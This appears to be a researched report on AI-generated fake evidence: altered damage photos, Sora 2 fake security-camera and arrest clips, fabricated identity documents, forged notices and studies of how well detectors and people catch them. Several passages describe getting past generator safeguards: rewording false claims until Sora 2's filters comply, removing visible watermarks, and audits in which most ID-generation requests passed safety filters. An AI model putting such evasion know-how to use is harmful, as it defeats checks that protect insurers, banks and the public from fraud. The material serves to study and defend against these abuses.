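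A London-based academic booked an Airbnb apartment in Manhattan for two and a half months in 2025 but left after seven weeks because she felt unsafe in the area, according to Fox Business' *Airbnb apologizes after 'superhost' allegedly used AI-doctored photos*. The host then claimed she had caused more than $16,000 of damage. She denied it and noticed that the cracks in a coffee table differed between two of his photographs, according to PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025). The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) reports that Airbnb apologised, refunded her almost £4,300 and began an internal review of its handling of the case.

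Nobody has publicly established how the host made the pictures. The guest suspected AI, and many headlines repeated this, but an ordinary photo editor could also have produced the mismatched cracks. Her position was difficult either way, because a guest who has flown home can't go back to photograph an undamaged table.

Gao and the Airbnb guest both relied on a contradiction between two images of the same thing. That check is getting weaker now that image models can keep details consistent across several pictures.

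### New checks and their costs

Insurers can control how claimants photograph damage. In guided capture, the insurer's app opens the phone's camera and tells the claimant which views to take. Strict versions reject pictures from the phone's gallery, and some apps cryptographically sign each file as the phone takes it. Debevoise recommends photos from several angles and distances with an object of known size in the frame, or a live video call in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. These methods make it harder to submit a picture of damage that does not exist. They do not show when or how the damage happened, so a claimant can still pass off an old dent as a new one.

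Guided capture works badly for some honest people. A family whose pipe burst on Saturday may have had it repaired before opening a claim on Monday, so the photos they took at the time are their best evidence. The owner of a stolen laptop cannot take a new photo of it. Other claimants don't have a suitable phone or cannot use the app, and the insurer needs to give them another way to submit evidence without treating them as suspects.

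Inspecting the property in person is the most direct way to detect damage added to a photo, but it brings back the delay and expense that remote claims removed. For a small claim, the visit may cost more than the repair. Outside records are cheaper where they exist. Baluch (2026), in *AI-created images in insurance fraud and the impacts on clients, advisors*, reports that claims teams increasingly consult weather records, satellite images and earlier inspection reports. Korean insurers prefer that hospitals send them medical data directly, so that the claimant never handles the document. Baluch's article tells customers to expect requests for more detail and possible delays. It also advises them to film their homes regularly, record serial numbers and keep unedited originals, which is a lot of work for people who may never make a claim.

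Reuse checks look for other copies of a submitted image. Verisk searches the web and more than 600 million images contributed by participating insurers. Such a search might have found the images used in the LV= van, Higgins Range Rover and Admiral luggage cases. But a newly generated image has no earlier copy to match. Verisk's sales paper lists deepfake detection as a future feature.

A match also needs interpretation, since a person can have two genuine leaks in the same kitchen. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6215321*, the insurer ERGO said that a customer's photographs had already appeared in water-damage claims with her previous insurer, and found that the damage did not fit the incidents she described. An investigator did not recommend upholding her complaint, and the customer asked for an ombudsman to decide.

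Metadata checks compare the date, device and location stored in an image file with the claimant's account. Milliman warns that dishonest claimants can easily bypass these checks. The checks can also mislead an insurer about an honest claimant, as the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3332271* shows. A man claimed for a stolen laptop, and the metadata of two photographs gave dates after the theft. U K Insurance Limited declined the claim as fraudulent. He said that he had taken the pictures months earlier for a repair and that the metadata showed when he had uploaded them. He and his partner later learned of the fraud marker against them when a lender refused them a mortgage.

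The service's investigator at first sided with the insurer. In 2022 an ombudsman overturned that view, after a simple web search turned up people whose photo dates had changed when they downloaded pictures from cloud storage. She found that the metadata justified further investigation but was too narrow a basis for concluding that somebody had committed fraud, though she did not find that the claim was genuine. The insurer had to remove the marker and pay £300.

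Such mistakes are hard to count because many people never challenge them. Dutch insurers entered people in the industry's fraud register 3,567 times in 2024, according to the *CBV Factsheet* (2025) from the Verbond van Verzekeraars, the insurers' association. The Dutch complaints body decided 12 disputes about such entries that year. It upheld seven entries, shortened one and ordered insurers to delete four.

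## Security-camera and body-camera clips made with Sora 2

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that turns a written description into a short video with sound, along with an invitation-only iPhone app for sharing the results. The release made fake camera footage much easier to produce. Such footage is more often posted on social media than false damage photos are, and viewers there decide within seconds whether to believe it. Nobody on social media is responsible for checking the footage, while the insurers and sellers who receive damage photos have a reason to check them because they could lose money.

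Gabriel Petersson, a developer on the Sora team, posted one of the app's first hits, which he called CCTV footage of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stealing graphics cards from a Target store. A security guard catches Altman trying to leave with a box. Petersson said it was the most liked video on Sora. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Generates Realistic Videos of People Shoplifting*, describes it as a gag about OpenAI's costly hunt for hardware and quotes a commenter who wrote that every defence attorney now had "a pre-written motion" about video evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network* (2025) also lists fake footage of a famous tech boss shoplifting among the app's most popular videos, alongside Ronald McDonald in a police chase.

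Viewers who recognised Altman could guess that the clip was a joke, but they had fewer clues when a clip showed strangers.

### Invented raids, arrests and thefts

Immigration enforcement in the United States became a favourite subject. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* describes an account that posted a series of invented raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In one clip, an officer whose patch reads "POICE" leads Walmart workers towards a bus marked "IMMIGRATION AND CERS". According to Euronews (2026), one clip from a similar Facebook account drew 4 million views. Euronews also reports on a later batch of ICE clips, most without a watermark. The detection company TruthScan found that every clip in the batch lasted exactly 10 or 15 seconds, the two lengths Sora 2 offered. This is only a hint that they came from Sora 2, since other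 generators also make ten-second clips.

Lead Stories' *Videos Of NYPD Officers Arresting ICE Agents Are NOT Real* (2025) traces the videos to a TikTok user with at least two Sora accounts. Full Fact's *Videos of woman in niqab telling police ‘you can’t arrest me’* describes a British clip in which officers arrest shoplifters in a supermarket after one claims that being Muslim protects her. Elmas (2025), in *Video of police stopping roadside cook is AI*, describes a clip of an officer scolding a man for cooking curry beside a motorway. People shared it with anti-immigration comments even though it carried Sora's watermark. These clips present an invented offender as evidence about a whole group, and no real person can come forward to deny the offence.

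Other clips copy the look of a particular type of camera. Spilled's *Viral video showing Pokelawls getting arrested by police is completely AI-generated* describes fake body-camera footage of a streamer's arrest. The footage has realistic shake and background noise, and it fooled many viewers despite its comic dialogue. A harmless home-security clip of rabbits bouncing on a trampoline drew 203 million views on TikTok before people identified it as fake, according to Cork Safety Alerts' *Viral 'Cat In The Hat Sightings' Are AI-Generated*.

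### What each safeguard would stop

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes several safeguards, but none would reliably stop a user from generating ten seconds of shop-camera footage in which an invented man slips a bottle under his coat.

Before Sora 2 generates a video, classifiers check the text and any uploaded image, and block requests that break OpenAI's policies. Those policies prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, but a request for a security-camera clip may not mention deception. A film student and a shopkeeper with a grudge could send the same request. The classifiers also look for graphic violence, so they would be more likely to block a request for a bloody assault.

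After the video is generated, more classifiers and a reasoning model trained on the content policies review its frames, a transcript of its sound and a description of the scene. This check can catch gore or nudity that the prompt concealed. The prompt for the shoplifting clip conceals nothing, and any false caption would be added after the check. OpenAI acknowledges that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers". In its published tests, the safeguards blocked between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category. The categories include violence, self-harm and political persuasion but not fabricated evidence, so the results don't include a blocking rate for clips like this one.

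The likeness rules protect real people. At launch, Sora 2 blocked text requests for videos of public figures. It also blocked videos of other real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo. OpenAI barred video uploads and restricted photos of realistic people, so the shopkeeper would have trouble making a theft clip from a neighbour's photo. But the rules don't cover an invented thief, and they cannot prevent someone from posting a blurry clip of a stranger and claiming it shows the neighbour. The system card also mentions classifiers against certain fraudulent uses, but lists them among the extra safeguards for videos of real people.

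Videos downloaded from the Sora app or website carry a moving visible mark, so viewers who recognize it can tell that the clips are AI-generated. In *OpenAI's Sora*, an analysis for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) report that a free tool removed the mark in about four minutes, leaving a slight blur. Three Sora clips offered as proof that police had pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters drew millions of views even with the mark in place, and many users appeared to believe them.

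OpenAI attaches C2PA data, a signed record of origin, to every video. An investigator with the original file can read it, but a person watching a reposted copy usually can't, because platforms tend to lose the data, as Gregory points out in *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing*.

OpenAI can also act after a video is published. It told NewsGuard that it had internal search tools for tracing videos back to Sora. It told Full Fact that it had banned the user who made one misleading video, though the clip had spread to Facebook by then.

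### Tests of Sora and its successors

NewsGuard's analysts tested the filters on 14 October 2025. They took the 20 most recent false claims in the company's database, leaving out six about named officials because Sora was supposed to block public figures. They entered each claim as a plain statement and tried up to two rewordings after a refusal. Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. The videos included scenes of a Moldovan election official destroying ballots, immigration officers detaining a toddler, and a Coca-Cola spokesperson withdrawing a Super Bowl sponsorship that Coca-Cola did not have.

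The four refusals followed no obvious rule. Two concerned medical claims, and a third concerned a conspiracy theory about an attack on a British synagogue. The fourth concerned a claim that the National Guard had pepper-sprayed protesters, nearly the same subject as the three viral clips. OpenAI may have tightened its filters after those clips were made, or the people who made them may have worded their requests differently. The filters do seem to have changed during October, since an indirect description of Ukraine's president produced a lookalike on the 10th but failed on the 15th and 16th.

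The 80% figure is not a success rate for fake camera footage, because most of the videos took the form of news broadcasts and 20 claims is a small sample. The toddler video is closer in format to evidence, and Rubinson and Chomnalez found it more realistic than the blurry picture that accompanied the original rumour.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora (AP, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that the company cited growing demand for computing power and a new focus on simulation research for robotics. OpenAI did not mention fake footage. According to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April, and access for outside developers was planned to end on 24 September.

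People have continued to make fake camera clips without the Sora app. In August 2026, an X user posted clips of police tackling scooter thieves in London. Lead Stories' *FAKE Clips Of UK Police Tackling Scooter Thieves Were Made With AI* (2026) found visual glitches in them and no credible news reports of the incidents. People can now make such clips with hosted models such as Kling, Seedance and Gemini Omni, or with open-weight models.

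Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, asked five newer hosted generators (HappyHorse, Runway, Kling, Seedance 2.0 and Hailuo) to animate scenes from wars, disasters and other public events. The services returned 8,736 of the 9,150 requested videos, or 95%. The result suggests that crisis subject matter rarely triggers a filter, but the study did not test false claims as NewsGuard did, and many of the scenes, such as a rocket launch, gave a provider no reason to refuse.

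### Crisis videos in front of detectors and viewers

Liang and colleagues made the videos to test whether software or people could recognise them as fake. They began with 1,830 real clips in ten categories, including armed conflict, public safety and accidents. They gave nine generators, five hosted and four open-weight, the first frame and a written description of each clip, so that the fakes continued real scenes. This produced 16,056 fakes.

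Seven conventional detectors had done well on earlier public tests, with AUC scores between 67.6% and 98.6%. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real video, so guessing yields 50%. On the crisis videos, the seven detectors' average AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. When the researchers allowed each detector to wrongly flag 5% of real videos, the detectors caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of a generator's fakes, compared with the 5% that random flagging would catch.

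General-purpose AI models did little better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of those tested, averaged about 63% accuracy with real and fake videos weighted equally. GPT-5.5 called nearly every video real, so it recognised almost all the real ones but caught fewer than 5% of the fakes. Both models have successors, which may do better.

Skyra, a specialised detector, initially seemed more accurate, at about 69%. When the researchers gave it the same frames with frame numbers instead of timestamps, its accuracy fell to about 55%. In its training data, clips that ended at exactly five seconds were more likely to be fake, so it had probably learned to rely partly on the timestamps.

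Twenty people also judged the videos without knowing which were generated, and each video received three judgments.

| Source of the video | Judged real | Uncertain | Judged generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 71.9% | 5.3% | 22.8% |
| Four open-weight generators, average | 26.3% | 5.0% | 68.6% |
| Five hosted generators, average | 40.6% | 6.5% | 52.9% |
| Kling | 47.7% | 7.3% | 45.1% |
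| Seedance 2.0 | 51.9% | 7.4% | 40.7% |

After a further round of review, 633 fakes, about 4% of the total, had convinced all five people who saw them. The reviewers knew that some videos were fake, a warning people don't get when scrolling through a feed. But the researchers had removed the sound, which can expose a fake, and the reviewers did not see the comments from other viewers that come with real posts.

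To imitate reposting, the researchers converted a sample of the videos between formats, halved their resolution, reduced them to eight frames per second and added a news badge. Across five configurations of the specialised detectors, the share of fakes caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. The test did not track how clips actually spread on platforms.

Detection software may also rely on the watermark that viewers can see. Wang, Liu and Sun (2025), in *RobustSora*, compared detection of generated videos with and without watermarks. Removing the watermark lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points on Sora 2 clips, compared with 3 to 6 points on Pika and Open-Sora 2 clips. In a control experiment, the editing itself accounted for at most 2 points. Software therefore helps less when someone has removed the watermark and viewers can no longer look for it themselves.

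### Why the format helps a fake

People expect security footage to look bad because it comes from cheap, fixed cameras and is compressed to save space. A viewer may excuse flaws that would look suspicious in an ordinary video. A clock in the corner also suggests that the footage was recorded automatically. Researchers have measured some related effects on detection software, but claims about the effect on human belief rest mostly on expert opinion.

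The evidence on resolution and compression is the strongest. In the crisis study, halving the resolution of already converted videos cut the share of fakes that specialised detectors caught from 29.9% to 7.9%. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, most of them fake, after simulating repeated uploads to social media. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of real videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. The AUC of one detector, WaveRep, fell from 0.93 before compression almost to chance after five rounds.

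*Seeing What Matters* (2025), the WaveRep paper by Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, found that generators leave faint regular patterns in the fine detail of a video, and that compression greatly weakens them. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) also found that blur, rescaling and compression shrink the measurable difference between real and generated video. These results apply mainly to copies that people have passed around. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 60% of the videos were compressed at least five times. Police who collect a file directly from a shop's recorder have more detail to examine.

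The evidence on a fixed viewpoint is indirect. Gemini scored videos with little movement 5.5 to 8.4 points lower for "fake" evidence than lively ones, while the conventional detectors showed no clear difference. The measure covered movement anywhere in the picture, so it does not isolate the effect of a stationary camera. The evidence on overlaid text is also partial. Adding the news badge to converted videos reduced the share that the specialised detectors caught from 29.9% to 14.0%, although the scene had not changed. A clock might have a similar effect, but the researchers did not test one.

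Liu and colleagues also grouped security-camera footage with scenes of war, crime, accidents and disasters. Two detectors that reason about a video's content did worse on fakes in this group. Their detection rates fell by about 13 percentage points, leaving one at a third of its usual rate. The researchers blame poor picture quality, chaotic motion and plausible stories, but they did not test these causes separately or report a figure for security footage alone.

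Poor cameras can also cause detectors to reject real footage. The rate at which a detector called D3 wrongly flagged real videos was 39 percentage points higher for those with focusing problems, colour fringes, skewed motion or sensor noise than for others. Sensor noise is common in low light, so such software could wrongly flag a shopkeeper's genuine footage of a night-time burglary.

None of these experiments tested whether people more readily believe a scene when it looks like security footage. Short clips are probably more convincing because there is less time for a visible error to appear. In one of the fake supermarket arrests, an officer's hat vanished after about four seconds. Some common advice for spotting fakes doesn't work for this format. Cork Safety Alerts tells readers to look for static backgrounds, but real fixed cameras record those too. Gregory argues that telling people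 to "spot the glitch" is becoming hopeless in general.

Footage without a camera operator doesn't raise the obvious question of who was filming and why. But a real security camera has an owner, and a police force keeps its officers' body-camera recordings, so a journalist can ask either for the original. Cork Safety Alerts has a related and more useful suggestion, to distrust any "caught on camera" video without a named place, date or credible source.

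### Police call-outs and public corrections

Fake footage and pictures have already wasted police time. In Newark, New Jersey, officers searched for escaped monkeys and found none. The city's public safety director said any photos or videos of the animals were probably AI-generated. Other call-outs began with still images that pranksters sent privately. Ireland's police, the Garda, said pictures of invented home intruders had led to several emergency deployments (Her.ie, 2025). OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025) records the same kind of hoax in the United States and Britain. A relative who receives such a picture has good reason to call the police before checking whether it is real.

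In the summer of 2026, TikTok users began making horror clips of the Dr Seuss character the Cat in the Hat, some in the style of doorbell and police camera footage. Cork Safety Alerts found tutorials that recommended Kling for making them. The clips worried some Wexford residents, and the local Garda posted a correction on Facebook saying that the cat "was not in your driveway while you were out", as quoted in the Irish Examiner's *‘Cat in the Hat’ stalking Wexford residents is AI-generated, gardaí say*.

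A correction like this can lead people to conclude, wrongly, that every sighting is fake. Miller (2026), in *Creepy 'Cat in the Hat' trend targets schools*, reports that American police arrested several juveniles after people used AI versions of the character to threaten schools. Miller also mentions a costumed figure who allegedly chased a teenage girl. Police still have to investigate such reports, since the figure could be a real person in a costume.

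Altered footage can also harm the real people it shows. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* that TikTok users changed recordings of real arrests to show officers kissing and groping the women in custody. The edits falsely accuse the officers and sexually humiliate the women. Sora 2's launch restrictions on uploads were aimed at this kind of misuse, not at clips like the one of the invented shoplifter.

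Police statistics give little indication of how often any of this happens. The Police Service of Northern Ireland's *Incident and Crime Statistics, Calls for Service* (2026) cites an increase in reports about generative AI and 48 call records found in a keyword search. Such a search can include complaints unrelated to footage, and it misses calls from people who did not realise AI was involved.

### WITNESS and disputed human-rights footage

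Gregory leads WITNESS, a human-rights organisation whose Rapid Response Force asks forensic specialists to examine suspicious media, including both fabrications and real recordings that someone has called fake. In one case, a foreign influence campaign circulated a video made with AI from a still photograph as footage of a prison bombing. In another, people believed a fictional protester's confession to violence even though the video carried AI labels.

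In a harder case, military leaders appeared to call for attacks on civilians in walkie-talkie audio. Detection tools indicated that the recording might be authentic, but they perform poorly on underrepresented languages and unfamiliar formats. The result was so weak that people could still dismiss the recording as AI-generated.

Gregory says that in a third of WITNESS's recent cases, people had dismissed real content as AI-made. Those cases cover only disputed material that reached specialists, so the figure cannot show how often people reject real footage in general. Many of the cases probably predate Sora 2, since he wrote soon after it appeared.

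Other human-rights groups have asked WITNESS to confirm evidence of atrocities before anyone has challenged it, because they expect it to be called fake. Each check requires a lot of skilled work, so the team can take on only selected, high-profile cases. Gregory adds that detectors are less reliable on material from countries such as Sudan and Myanmar because of poor recordings and gaps in training data.

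## Identity cards and official notices

Governments design passports, driving licences and identity cards to be hard to copy and easy to check. But some of these features help only an official holding the document, and companies that open accounts online often see only a photograph of it. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges ask for the photograph because "know your customer" (KYC) rules require financial firms to establish who their customers are.

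### What an identity check examines

A thorough check compares the document's layout and typefaces with those of a genuine document of the same type. Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) point out in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of attacks on identity documents, that genuine documents of the same type differ very little from one another. A misplaced field or a wrong font therefore stands out.

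Software can also read the machine-readable zone, the lines of letters, digits and chevrons at the foot of a passport's photo page. The zone repeats details such as the document number and date of birth, and adds check digits, which the issuer calculates from other characters in the zone. If someone changes the birth date but leaves the old check digit, the two usually won't match. But the formula is public, so correct check digits show only that the zone is consistent with itself.

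Security printing includes fine background patterns, tiny text, holograms, and inks that change colour or glow under ultraviolet light. Many documents also contain a chip that stores the holder's details with the issuing state's digital signature. A forger can copy the look of a passport but cannot sign altered data without the state's secret key. Checking the chip requires a suitable reader, and Das and colleagues warn that criminals may relay data from somebody else's genuine chip. Finally, the company checking the document compares the portrait with the applicant's face, usually in a selfie or a short video that should show a live person.

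| Feature | Can one uploaded photo show it? | What a fuller check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, typefaces, machine-readable zone | Yes, if the photo is sharp | A genuine example to compare |
| Tiny text and background patterns | Only in a very detailed image | A scanner or magnifier |
| Holograms and colour-changing ink | Only from one angle | The card in hand, or a video of someone tilting it |
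| Ultraviolet ink, raised print, card material | No | The card in hand |
| The chip's digital signature | No | A chip reader, such as a suitable phone |
| Match to a live face | No, only the printed portrait | A live capture of the applicant |

### Vinogradov's experiment

In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested whether public image models could reproduce these features. The models included GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana Pro, Seedream 4.5, Qwen-Edit, and several versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion. To simulate a fraudster with little technical skill, he used them without further training. He then examined the results as a document examiner would.

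He gave the models four tasks. In one, they generated a card from scratch and got the general layout and colours right, but much of the text was gibberish and the cards looked too clean. In another, they had to place a finished card design in an everyday scene, as if someone had photographed it on a table. They deformed letters, smoothed out security patterns and sometimes made the card the wrong size.

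The other two tasks were to replace a portrait and to add text. New portraits looked like digital photographs, without the texture of laser engraving or the irregular dots of inkjet printing. The models also flattened background patterns around the portrait, which they should have left unchanged. Added text often differed from the original in font, size or spacing, and genuine text nearby sometimes became unreadable.

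In a January 2026 paper, Vinogradov concluded that the models copied the surface appearance of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features. He considered the threat limited where checks examine a document's material and texture.

This was one person's qualitative judgement. He did not count how often each model failed, mix the fakes with genuine cards for a blind comparison, or submit any of them to a working identity check. The experiment is good evidence that a trained examiner with a clear image could find faults in these models' output, but a bank could not use it to estimate how many such images its own system would accept.

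### When the checker sees only a photo

Vinogradov acknowledges that blur, compression and poor lighting hide the details an examiner relies on, in both genuine and fake documents. He adds that fraudsters have already passed real checks with manipulated documents, which suggests that some companies look mainly at a document's general appearance.

In February 2024, 404 Media reported on OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of fake identity documents for $15. The pictures could show a card lying on a carpet, as if its owner had just photographed it. 404 Media used one of the site's pictures to pass identity verification at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX.

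OnlyFake claimed to use "neural networks", but Vinogradov suspected that it relied mostly on templates. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) largely supports this. The site's creator, Yuriy Nazarenko, told Cox that he started by editing scans in Photoshop, sometimes spending a week on one document. He then made templates and built a website that filled them in automatically. He added generative AI later. Nazarenko pleaded guilty in the United States and served a year in prison.

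Das and colleagues describe the more than 10,000 documents he sold as AI-generated, which probably overstates what AI contributed. The sales figures are also imprecise. According to the US Department of Justice, the site took in more than $1 million, which at $15 each would mean about 67,000 documents. Either 10,000 is far below the true number or many customers paid for something more expensive.

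Image models have improved since Vinogradov's tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*), and newer versions have followed. Gibberish was the easiest to see of the faults Vinogradov found, but it is a much less reliable sign of AI generation now that models can write legible text in structured layouts.

AI or Not's *Synthetic Identity Documents at Scale* (2026) describes an audit of 16 commercial image generators in which 69 of 75 attempts (92%) got past the safety filters. Only five models produced high-fidelity results, so the 92% measures how often a generator complied, not how often an identity check accepted the image. AI or Not sells a detector, which it says caught all the fakes. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reports that the documents looked authentic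 to human reviewers, which is a lower standard than Vinogradov's.

How convincing a fake card looks also depends on its language. Das and colleagues asked multimodal models to fill in text fields 200 times, and found correctly formed characters in 98% of English fields but only 12% of Chinese and 6% of Bengali ones. Malformed characters reveal a fake only if somebody reads the card carefully. The fact-checking organisation Dismislab reports that people in Bangladesh use identity cards for banking, SIM registration and travel, where the cards often get little more than a visual check. The gap between scripts may also close as developers improve multilingual text.

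None of these later results shows a generated card passing close physical inspection, so that part of Vinogradov's conclusion still holds. It offers little reassurance to a company that accepts a single photograph. Some popular claims, though, overstate the threat. In April 2025 the Polish researcher Borys Musielak used GPT-4o to make a copy of his own passport in five minutes and wrote that most automated checks "would likely accept" it. Paganini (2025), in *Expert used ChatGPT-4o to create a replica of his passport*, repeats this under a headline about bypassing KYC, although it was a prediction, not a test result.

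In 2024 the FBI and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, warned that criminals were using generative AI to alter or fabricate identity documents for bank and loan fraud. In September 2025 Singapore's financial regulator issued guidance that, as Vinogradov summarises it, encourages firms to compare documents with trusted records and verify holograms and tiny print. Because a photo can leave out these features, firms can also ask for a short video of the customer tilting the card and require high-resolution images, though the resolution requirement may exclude honest customers with old phones.

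Musielak favoured digital identity wallets, and Biometric Update reports that the verification company Inverid recommends reading the chip. Kimery (2026), in *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity*, reports that Congress, the US Treasury and the standards agency NIST are also advancing forms of identity that people can verify cryptographically.

### Attacks on cameras and uploads

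Das and colleagues distinguish two ways of getting a fake into an identity check. In a presentation attack, someone holds a printed card or a screen in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, someone bypasses the camera and puts an image or video directly into the system. Printer dots and screen patterns can reveal a presentation attack, but an injected file may contain neither. Entrust's Simon Horswell said in Crowdfund Insider's *Fraud Officially Crossed the Digital Divide in 2024* that more firms were letting customers upload images as pressure grew to make opening an account convenient.

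The survey also divides forgeries into four classes according to the skill and tools involved:

- crude copies and edits, such as a photograph of a card on a screen
- composites that use parts of genuine documents
- AI edits to a face or text field
- documents that AI generates in full

In the researchers' judgement, full generation is the hardest method to detect because it does not start with a genuine card that editing could disturb. They say the two older methods remain important in practice.

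One survey uses the term "Reality Gap" for the difference between the conditions in which researchers test detectors and those in which companies use them. Privacy law makes it difficult to share genuine identity cards, so eight of the nine public collections in the survey consist of mock-ups or synthetic documents. The ninth contains only fragments of Spanish cards, from 30 people. A detector trained on those fragments made no errors on one of the other collections.

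A harder test by Das and colleagues produced much worse results. They reconstructed card designs from public reference images, used generative editing to replace the names and faces, and printed 140 fakes on plastic. They photographed the fakes with four devices, producing 560 images, and added 136 images of genuine documents. They then tested nine publicly available models and detectors.

At its standard setting, GPT-5 accepted 37% of the fakes and rejected 6% of the genuine documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 24% and rejected 18%. When the threshold was adjusted to accept only 1% of fakes, all nine models rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents, which would make that setting unusable for a bank.

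Both of those models have successors. The test covered only printed cards, not injected files, and did not include the commercial systems that companies use. In earlier competitions, models trained on large private collections clearly outperformed those trained on public data, so results for public detectors may understate how well commercial checks work. Other benchmarks suggest a general weakness. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) found that detectors do much worse on AI-made documents than on other AI-made pictures.

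Das and colleagues report that a team under Li grouped 20,448 real Canadian identity cards by visual similarity and found 276 cases of fraud, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. These were physical fakes, so even a perfect detector of AI images might not have helped.

### Entrust's count of fake documents

Entrust's 2023–24 figure of 57.46% for the share of digital forgeries in document fraud is now out of date. *The Professionalization of Fraud*, which Entrust published in November 2026, gives 28.4% for September 2025 to August 2026.

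| Entrust's label for the year | Physical counterfeits | Physical forgeries | Digital counterfeits | Digital forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 72.7% | 4.7% | 9.0% | 13.6% |
| 2023 | 73.2% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 16.7% |
| 2024 | 32.3% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 57.5% |
| 2025 | 46.7% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 34.8% |
| 2026 | 61.1% | 3.0% | 7.5% | 28.4% |

In the trade, "counterfeit" usually means an imitation of a whole document, and "forgery" means an altered genuine one. A fully generated card would therefore probably count as a digital counterfeit, and an AI-edited card as a digital forgery. Like the older figure, these categories don't separate AI fakes from other fakes.

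A year earlier, Entrust had described the 35% share for 2025 as "up from a 29% average between 2022 and 2024". The average is correct, but the comparison leaves out the drop from 57.5% the year before.

Digital forgery has also declined as a proportion of all the documents Entrust checks. The overall rate of document fraud in those checks fell by 44% in two years, to 2.5%. Combined with the shares in the table, this suggests that digital forgeries fell from roughly 2.6% of documents to 0.7%. That decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that better image models have led to a surge of fake cards in identity checks.

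The fakes that Entrust misses are probably the best ones. Entrust graded 97.8% of fake documents as easy to spot in 2025 but only 59.8% in 2026, while the share graded as medium difficulty rose from about 2% to 39%. A change that large in one year may partly reflect how the company grades documents. Entrust also reports that injection attacks rose by 224%, and that many used genuine photos, videos or documents that belonged to other people.

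### Notices with no registry behind them

In 2025 the North Korean group Kimsuky reportedly used generative AI to forge South Korean military identity cards, which it included in deceptive emails to defence personnel. Das and colleagues list this among attacks on identity documents, but a card in an email only has to convince the recipient. Official notices also often arrive by email.

Wu and colleagues describe April 2026 reports by two Chinese news outlets, Jiemian News and The Paper, on fabricated corporate announcements. One was a poster for an executive appointment that had not happened, and another was a forged statement that a company was dissolving. Reporters at both outlets also tried replacing portraits, names and dates in images of identity documents by chatting with an AI tool. Wu and colleagues caution that such tests do not measure how common these forgeries are or how reliably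 a model can make them.

Even if an edited identity card looks perfect, a bank with access to the issuer's records can see that the number belongs to someone else. An appointment poster usually has no such number and no standard design, and few readers know what the company's previous announcements looked like. Companies also publish genuine posters as ordinary image files, which have no chip or hologram to check, and a forger can produce the same kind of file with an image generator.

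A company's dissolution statement is easier to check where a public register records dissolutions. But the company may announce its decision before the register shows it, so a missing entry does not prove that the statement is false.

Wu and colleagues advise recipients to confirm a notice with its issuer through an authenticated channel, and not to treat a logo, seal or reference number in the image as proof. A telephone number printed on the notice is also unreliable because the forger may have supplied it. A supplier that sees a dissolution statement can call a contact it already has at the company. If nobody answers until Monday, the supplier must decide whether to ship the goods and risk not being paid, or hold back an order over what may be a hoax.

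## Can people or software tell the difference?

A supplier who cannot reach the company must judge by the image alone, as must an approver who receives a receipt for a cash lunch. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often people and software can tell generated images from real ones this way. The experiment closest to everyday disputes used SLED-1400, a collection of 1,400 images that Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef describe in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026).

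Researchers gathered 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer disputes and insurance claims, with 20 in each of ten categories, such as car damage, spoiled food, deliveries and receipts. They left out professional-looking pictures and kept ones with blur, bad light or poor framing. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from every description, producing 1,200 fakes.

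The researchers recruited 136 adults online and showed each one ten real and ten generated images. Participants answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure" and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Four multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, gave the same kinds of answer for all 1,400 images. They were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL.

| Images | People | Four language models, average | Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four |
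|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught: Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Fakes caught: Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 99.5% |
| Fakes caught: Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 70.0% |
| Fakes caught: GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 28.0% |
| Fakes caught: Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 35.0% |
| Fakes caught: Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| Real photographs wrongly rejected | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |

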